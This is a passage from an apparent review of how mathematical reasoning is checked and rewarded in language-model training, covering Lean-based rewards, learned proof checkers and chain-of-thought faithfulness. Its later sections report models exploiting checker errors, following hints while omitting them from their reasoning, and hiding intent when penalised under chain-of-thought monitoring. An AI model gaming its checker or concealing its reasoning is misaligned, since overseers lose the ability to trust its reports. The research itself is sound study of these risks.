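Most of the improvement came from supplying the problem in formal language. Rewards for the separate arguments added one point to answer-only training, which beat random rewards by less than a point. Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the prose became more valid. They also kept only problems that Lean could read, and dropped those with the answer "true" or "false" if they lacked an accepted proof. The accuracies therefore don't cover problems that weren't successfully translated.

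In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train models that write proofs directly in Lean rather than in prose. Each proof is a sequence of tactics, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean reports which tactics cause errors, so checking the proof also produces step labels. These labels show whether a tactic is valid, while labels from sampled continuations show only whether a step is promising.

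If the proof succeeds, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.1. Training subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the ordinary answer advantage, but only on the tactic's first token, which usually names the command.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the ordinary advantage is +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. In a failed proof, the first token of each tactic gets −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88 before the error and −0.93 from the error onwards. The penalties for sound and faulty tactics therefore differ by only 0.05, and both are stronger than the penalty for the other tokens in the proof. The labels matter more when all the attempts fail, because the ordinary advantages are then zero.

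With 64 attempts per problem, the model STP-Lean proved 56.7% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal language. Answer-only training, which here rewards only complete proofs, added 1.2 points, and the combined reward added 2.5. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, neither helped with 64 attempts. Giving sound and faulty tactics in failed proofs the same penalty lowered the MiniF2F result by only half a point, as expected, since the two penalties differed so little.

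Checking takes time, and the time limit can affect what the model learns. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof. With a limit of 5 seconds, too many good proofs timed out and results were worse. A limit of 30 seconds was sometimes worse than 10 or 15, perhaps because a tighter limit encourages short proofs.

### The gap between prose and formal statement

These verdicts concern formulas, so they apply to ordinary reasoning only if the formulas mean the same thing as the prose. In Alex's case, a notice on the door might read "Managers have access". A translator could write this as "if someone is a manager, they have access", and then it doesn't follow that Alex, who isn't a manager, lacks access. But the writer may have meant that only managers have access, which becomes "if someone has access, they are a manager", and then the same inference is valid. The solver is right both times,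 but it can't determine which meaning the writer intended.

ProverQA avoids much of this difficulty. Its puzzles include explicit phrases such as "but not both", and the models receive a formula for every premise and every possible answer, whereas most questions people ask a model come without formulas. Zhang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

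Supplying the formulas has an advantage for training because the model can't make its task easier by changing the premises or the statement it has to prove. It controls only the steps in between, and if those all pass the check, the chosen answer follows from the given formulas.

The prose can still differ from the verified steps. Chen, Zhou and Zhang note that the formulas may not cover everything in the written reasoning, so an output can earn the full reward while its prose contains a mistake. A model could also guess the answer in prose and then write a valid formal proof. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have to read the formal steps or check that the prose matches them. *LeanPRM*'s dataset uses another language model for that check, which brings back the risk that the judge is wrong.

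Mathematical papers have the same problem on a larger scale. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and translating a written proof faithfully. Lean can accept a proof of the theorem even if the written argument is wrong, because the model translating it can change the argument until it works. They report that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof.

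They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. No translator can therefore always be faithful. The proof doesn't show how often translation goes wrong on ordinary texts, and their examples of mistranslation are better evidence of that risk.

A proof assistant also can't check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. A verified proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). In VeriLogic's printed example, every premise enters Lean as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean therefore wouldn't detect a mistranslated premise, and two contradictory premises would make every statement provable.

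Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The post also mentions a past bug in Lean itself that affected its soundness. Training could teach a model to exploit such a bug, as it teaches models to exploit the errors of learned checkers.

In late 2026, AI systems also produced Lean proofs of major open problems. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain polynomials are to compute. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. This is not true of the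 determinant, a similar quantity that has different plus and minus signs.

*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's proof fills 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Lean checked every step. People still have to compare the formal theorem and its definitions with the ones in the paper, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof. Many mathematicians will be willing to do this for one famous theorem, but a training run can involve thousands of statements, and nobody is likely to read them all.

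## Grading proofs that have no final answer

Suppose a model has to prove that 16/64 = 1/4. The question states the result, so every attempt can end with it, even one that gets there by cancelling the sixes. A program that compared only the last line with a key would give all these attempts the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Unlike a bare answer letter, a proof has to be graded entirely on its steps, because its last line carries no information about whether it is correct.

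Lean can check a proof written in a formal language, but people and models write most mathematics in prose. Two correct prose proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, so comparing a proof with a reference solution doesn't settle whether it is valid, and someone has to read it. Developers now train language models to read and score proofs, then use the scores to train other models to write them.

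### A checker that gives three scores

In the best-documented example, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to judge proofs and a generator to write them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0.

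The checker reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution. It writes a report on the faults it finds and ends with a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the checker's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report has the required parts and 0 otherwise. For a failed proof, a score of 0 earns 1, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a score of 1 earns nothing.

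This reward depends only on the score at the end of the checker's report, so a checker can receive the full reward for a wrong criticism. For example, an expert would give the proof that cancels the sixes a score of 0. If the checker's report also gives it 0, but on the grounds that 64 is not divisible by 16, the checker receives the full reward even though the objection is false and the report misses the real fault. This is a false positive in the checker's own work, because its report is a chain of thought that reaches the right final answer, the score, through invalid reasoning.

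### Checking the checker's objections

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, which means checking whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts rated some of the checker's reports as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. The checker's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

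where $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier $1 - |s' - s|$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating. Here are four possible reports on the proof that cancels the sixes.

| Report | Score given | Score reward | Rating of the report | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the invalid cancellation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the cancellation and invents a second fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
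| Invents a fault and misses the cancellation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last report gets a perfect rating because meta-verification checks only the faults that a report lists. The second model's instructions are to accept a report that lists no faults, even when the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward penalises missed faults.

This can make it safer to pass a doubtful proof than to guess what is wrong with it. If a proof deserves 0.5, a report that finds no faults earns 0.5, while one that gives the correct score but identifies the wrong fault earns nothing.

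With meta-verification in the reward, the average rating of the checker's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. The model that rated these reports had also supplied the reward, so part of the rise may come from the checker learning what that model accepts. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) also uses meta-verification, to train a checker of images.

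### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof and then a report on that proof in the checker's format, including a score. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

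Here $R_Y$ is the checker's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the generator's score for its own proof agrees with the checker's and the faults the generator reports are real.

| Proof, according to the checker | Generator's own assessment | For the proof | For the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Complete | Failed, with invented faults | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
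| Small flaws | Small flaws, correctly named | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Small flaws | Complete | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Failed | Failed, with the real faults named | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Failed | Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator can't score well by writing bad proofs and admitting their faults, because doing so earns at most 0.24. But when it can't repair a proof, it scores higher by reporting the fault than by hiding it. Repairing the proof, when possible, scores higher still, so the reward encourages the generator to look for faults before it finishes.

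The small weight on self-assessment matters most on problems the generator can't solve. Suppose all eight proofs in a group fail, and two come with accurate reports. The rewards are 0.24 for those two and 0 for the other six, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, as it did with step scores. On these problems, the generator learns only to assess its failures accurately.

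The reward doesn't train the model to express degrees of doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of having failed. The model gets 60% of the self-assessment reward on average if it calls the proof complete, and at most 40% if it calls the proof failed. Its average reward is therefore highest when it claims the proof is complete, even though that claim will be wrong four times in ten.

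### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and experts need longer to label each proof. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The checker writes several independent reports on the proof.
2. For each report that names faults, the model performs several meta-verifications. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm its faults.
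3. If enough valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no report names a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This works better than a majority vote because a subtle fault may show up in only a few reports. If each report has a 20% chance of finding the fault, at least one of eight independent reports will find it 83% of the time, but five or more will find it only 1% of the time. Meta-verification is necessary because otherwise a single invented fault could give a sound proof the wrong label. It is also easier than checking a proof from scratch, since the model only has to assess an objection that has already been raised.

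The procedure can't catch a fault that every report misses. A proof with such a fault gets a label of 1, and the next version of the checker learns to pass others like it. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

### Who graded the results

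For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote a pool of candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times itself. It then used the reports from those checks to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
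| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half, close to it on the harder half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own checker |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's own checker |

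The expert grades are good evidence that a model trained on a checker's scores can write valid proofs. They also show that the checker was reliable on these problems, because the fully solved problems were the ones whose proofs had passed all 64 checks.

The last two rows are weaker evidence. DeepSeek trained its generator to score well with the same family of checkers that graded the in-house problems, and the two competing models had no such training. Some of DeepSeek's lead could come from writing in a style that those checkers score highly.

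### When every check must pass

Many systems now accept a proof only if it passes all of several checks. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In their experiments, taking a majority vote over more readings hardly improved a checker. If a model usually misses a fault, most of its votes will be wrong however many there are. By contrast, rejecting a proof if any reading found an error kept helping as the number of readings grew.

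Suppose a checker misses a certain flaw 40% of the time. If eight readings were independent, all eight would miss it with probability $0.4^8$, which is less than 0.1%. But requiring a proof to pass every reading also rejects more sound proofs. If each reading wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, the proof passes all eight with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. With 64 readings, as in DeepSeek's search, it would pass less than 4% of the time.

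Real readings aren't independent, because the same model usually does them all, as with the three readings by Wen and colleagues' judge. An average miss rate of 40% could mean that the model always misses 30% of flaws and misses each of the others one time in seven. Eight readings would then catch nearly all of the others but still miss the same 30%. Wrong rejections also cluster. If the model always objects to the same 5% of sound proofs and never to the rest, 95% of sound proofs still pass all eight readings.

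Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results in *AdvancedMathBench* that show how far real checks are from being independent. They built a checker from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B and added one ingredient at a time. The table gives its results on 94 held-out proofs.

| Checker | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
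| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward that also covers the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With more sound proofs as well | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With all of eight readings required to pass | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

If the eight readings in the last row had been independent, only 19% of sound proofs would have passed, and fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000. In fact, 79.4% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones passed. The rule therefore rejected far fewer sound proofs than independence would predict, but accepted far more flawed ones.

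Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this for nine language models on a judging task that doesn't involve proofs. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$, and the number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

which is 2.18 for nine judges. By this formula, no number of judges with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never have been.

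Huang and colleagues tried to make the readings differ by having each one cover a different part of the proof. In their progressive method, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error it finds. With three levels, this takes at most seven readings. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs, the method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

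Some of that fall may come from mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the benchmark counts as correct but GPT-5 rejected. Nine had a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine had a minor fault, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a much weaker checker, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. How well a strict rule works therefore depends on whether the checker's objections are sound, which is also the reason for meta-verification.

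### Strict rules in search and in training

How strict the acceptance rule should be depends on what the verdict is for. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof-writing system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on example proofs and checks, and one trained by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's proof reward but without the self-assessment part. The researchers compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs, many chosen because they were hard to judge. A jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs were correct.

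| Readings that must pass | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 77.2 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 35.8 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| Last two together, 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| Last two together, 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 40.6 | 23.6 |
| Last two together, 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 69.1 | 43.7 |

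NVIDIA's system used the 16-of-16 rule, which rejects four out of five sound proofs. This does little harm in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, and the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better. Accepting a flawed proof is worse because it ends the search on that problem.

Rejecting a sound proof does more harm in training, because the proof earns no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, measures the remaining signal by the difference in the last column. As with $\alpha - \beta$ in Wen and colleagues' theorem, the model can't learn if the difference is zero, and training makes it worse if the difference is negative. By this measure, the rule that works best for NVIDIA's search would be the weakest training reward in the table.

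The kinds of mistakes a checker makes also matter, because training can teach the model to exploit them. In one experiment that the review covers, the model found outputs that its judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Empty outputs made up 88% of those wrongly accepted. Even with a large difference, a lenient rule is risky if the flawed proofs it accepts share a feature that the model can learn to reproduce.

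The all-must-pass rule also let through two flawed proofs. NVIDIA's panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of these full marks. One of the other two had a trivial wording error, while the second relied on a false claim of symmetry and reached a conclusion that a counterexample disproves. Making the rule stricter would not have removed these errors, because all three versions of the model had passed both proofs in all eight of their readings.

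### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues also measured how often a checker reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Their VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level results. Experts read each proof to the end, even after finding an error, and marked which errors were fatal and which a small correction would fix. A language model then compared each checker's report with the expert's. This is a stronger form of meta-verification than DeepSeek's because it also reveals errors that the checker missed, but it needs an expert annotation for every proof.

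| Checker | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected for adequate reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. A reward based only on the verdict would have reinforced all of them. In the ablation above, adding the reasons to the reward raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, even when only the verdict counted in the test. This suggests that grading the reasons helps, but with 94 proofs the difference amounts to only a few cases.

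GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, compared with Intern-S2's 17, but it accepted only 112 flawed proofs, compared with Intern-S2's 251. In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 had treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error. Most of the flaws that both models missed were gaps in the reasoning or incomplete arguments, which a reader can overlook if each line seems fine by itself.

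Better provers were also better at rejecting flawed proofs. On a matched set of 31 problems, the rank correlation between the two skills was 0.78. The correlation between proving ability and overall checking ability was only 0.21, because the best provers also tended to reject sound proofs.

Kong and colleagues used their trained checker to grade new proofs of 245 problems, accepting a proof only if it passed all eight readings. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, scored 54.0% and 40.0%. The checker rejected a fifth of the sound proofs it was tested on, so it may understate the scores of strong models. It isn't clear by how much, because those test proofs were chosen for being hard to judge.

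### Training on the verdict alone

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained checkers with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the proof and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on the faults that the checker reports, so the loophole that DeepSeek found remains.

The work's main contribution is a dataset of 20,904 labelled proofs. Three language models judged each generated proof, one of them three times, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed. They then grouped the proofs by source, generating model and prompting method, and had people check a sample from each group. Of the 30 groups, 18 passed this audit, with an average agreement of 94.3% between the models' verdicts and people's. The audit took less than 100 hours, while labelling every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200. However, the agreement rule probably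 removes many of the hardest cases, as the consensus filter for step labels does.

Training on the verdict alone was unstable. A checker that guesses is right about half the time, so early training reinforced many bad reports. The reports began to contain repeated phrases, interruptions and sudden verdicts without an argument. Once such reports were rewarded, training often collapsed within five to ten steps. Yang and colleagues added a language model that looks for these signs and withholds the reward when it finds them. It flagged up to 2% of reports, with about 96% accuracy. It doesn't assess the mathematics, so a fluent report with an invented fault still earns the full reward if its verdict is correct.

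The length of the reports caused the other instability. Reports that accept a proof can be shorter than reports that reject one, because a rejection needs an explanation. Standard group-relative training gives every report the same total weight, so each token in a short report counts for more, and the checker drifted towards brief approvals. Weighting all tokens equally made the reports longer and longer. Mixing the two weightings kept the length stable.

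The largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini judged 74.6% correctly. On two outside benchmarks, the ProofVerifier model scored 81.3% and 69.4%.

The smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, graded 76.8% of the test proofs correctly, but a breakdown by type of error implies that it rejected only about 57% of the flawed ones. If its grades were used as the reward in training, it would accept more than four flawed proofs in ten.

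### Newer systems

Some teams avoid open-ended grading by giving the checker a marking scheme. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write a seven-point scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. One scheme gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it repeats. A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, then awards the points. Unfinished proofs can earn partial credit, so fewer groups of outputs have identical rewards. A possible drawback is that a valid proof may not pass through the listed stages.

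QED-Nano has only 4 billion parameters, but it scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench in a single attempt. When it could summarise its work and continue for up to two million tokens, it scored 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro.

Others use DeepSeekMath-V2 as a ready-made checker. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model first on final answers, then with DeepSeekMath-V2 grading whole solutions. Before grading, a program replaces any output that contains stray formatting markers or heavy repetition, because the model could otherwise learn to earn rewards by confusing the checker. With repeated checking and revision, the model scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO 2025 problems, the gold-medal standard.

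Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, earned a perfect score at the 2026 IMO. The company submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 solved all six of the same problems. Each proof was audited by a different model from the one that wrote it, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

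Official graders also marked the proofs from NVIDIA's system, so the model graders can be compared with people. The system scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. Its own checker and the jury of outside models had both given it about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both had given credit to proofs that earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot" in model-based checking. Two points on two proofs is weak evidence, but the same jury decided which of the 300 audited proofs were correct. If it misses the same errors as the checkers, the true share of flawed proofs that they accept is higher than 1.1%.

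## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer, and what rewarding it risks

A model that has seen 16/64 = 1/4 many times can give the answer without working it out. If it first writes that 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, a step checker would pass the output, because both steps are true and support the answer. But the model would have answered 1/4 anyway, so the division played no part in producing the answer.

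Whether the written reasoning produced the answer hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. It does matter when people read the reasoning to learn about the model, for example to predict how it will handle 26/64 or to find out why it rejected a loan application. They need the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be invalid, as when a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes and writes that it did so.

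### Cutting the chain short

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used two measures to test whether training that rewards only the final answer makes models rely on the reasoning they write.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. A program cuts the chain off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the same probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is the average difference between the two:

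$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a chain has ten tokens, and the probability of the answer is 0.2 for the first five and 1 from the sixth onwards. Each of the first five tokens contributes 0.61, and the score is about 0.3. If the model is certain of its answer from the start, the score is 0.

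Sufficiency measures whether the chain is clear enough to lead a reader to an answer. A program removes the final answer from the chain, and GPT-4o-mini works out an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. The test is lenient because a chain can skip steps and still pass.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards, separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, algorithm and maths problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of these tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, as its chain of thought.

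A chain can get a low score even when it produced the answer. If the probability in the ten-token example had jumped to 1 at the second token, the score would have been only 0.06. A reasoning model that finds the answer early and then rechecks it at length would therefore get a low score.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no chain of thought. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the direct model was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the reasoning model. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. So the model didn't need its chain of thought on the low-scoring tasks. Answer rewards can't be expected to favour valid reasoning on such tasks, because the theorem of Wen and colleagues assumes that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

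Across the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In a separate experiment on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These results suggest that training makes the chain of thought matter when the model can't learn the task without it.

### Two remedies, and what they don't fix

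The first remedy is to show the model some worked solutions before the answer-only training. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write step-by-step explanations, then trained the small model to imitate them without showing it the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after the answer-only training that followed.

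| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two scores to the answer reward, so an output gets a higher reward if its chain is sufficient or causally important. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could make its chain sufficient by copying the question into it, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

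But neither measure tests validity. The output that cancels the sixes can do well on both, because the cancellation leads the model to 1/4 and would lead a reader there too. Yu and colleagues print some outputs with the same weakness. After training on MATH, a model had to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. The researchers present this chain as an improvement on the vague one the model produced before training.

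Another model, trained with the sufficiency reward, had to find how many swaps would make the digits of 11111000000 alternate. It answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps", although three swaps are enough. The model had learned from the reward to write concrete steps, but the steps were wrong.

The sufficiency measure builds on *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that are easier to verify. Legibility in this sense means that a reader can easily check the solution, but a legible solution may be quite different from the process that produced the answer.

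### What models leave out of their reasoning

A chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit something important. In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. In cases where the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

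Answer-only training on hard maths and programming problems at first raised the share of faithful chains of thought by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another. The shares then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

In another experiment, models were rewarded for wrong answers that matched a hint. They learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. The reward depended only on the answer, so a chain of thought can be unfaithful even when it hasn't been graded.

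These early results come from models that newer ones have replaced, and the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks a model might have to write down its real reasoning.

Overseers often don't need a chain of thought to be fully faithful. They need it to be monitorable, meaning that a reader can tell what the model is doing, and in particular whether it is about to cause harm. A chain that omits a great deal may still include a line that shows this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", which models wrote before misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring chains can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

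Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this works. The first is that a long enough calculation has to pass through the chain of thought. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from the later layers can return to the earlier ones only through the text the model writes. The second is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Anthropic's test with hints covered only this tendency, because a model doesn't need a chain of thought to copy a letter from a hint.

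The stronger protection is that a model has to write out some of its reasoning to solve a hard task. But the part an overseer most wants to see might be short enough for the model to do without writing it, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

Results on answer-only training are mixed here too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that such training can make chains of thought easier to monitor as a side effect, probably because the model comes to use a narrower set of reasoning patterns. The gain was negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer outputs may reduce it.

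### The dispute over rewarding the chain

The case for step rewards is that, unlike answer rewards, they can favour reasoning that people endorse. Korbak and colleagues accept that they might also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge.

The case against rewarding written reasoning is that the reward depends only on what the model writes. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for 16/64 and includes a note giving away the answer, B. A model that uses the note could write "the note gives B", or it could write out the division and leave out the note, and either way it would answer correctly. A step checker fails the first output, because the note isn't a mathematical argument, and passes the second. If the reward is the product of the step score and the answer check, the first output gets 0 and the second gets 1. Training then makes the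 model less likely to mention the note, whether or not it stops using it.

In this example the step checker works perfectly and the steps are valid, so the risk doesn't come from a model exploiting the checker's errors, and a more accurate checker wouldn't help.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. This shows that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. However, most step rewards in research on maths are for valid inferences, and the finding doesn't show how much harm rewarding correct algebra would do.

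Bowen Baker of OpenAI has worked on both sides of this question. He co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which made the case for step supervision in 2023, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The role of the chain changed between the two papers. In the earlier paper, the solutions were the model's output, written to be read. A reasoning model writes its chain before its output, and training treats the chain as a means to a good answer.

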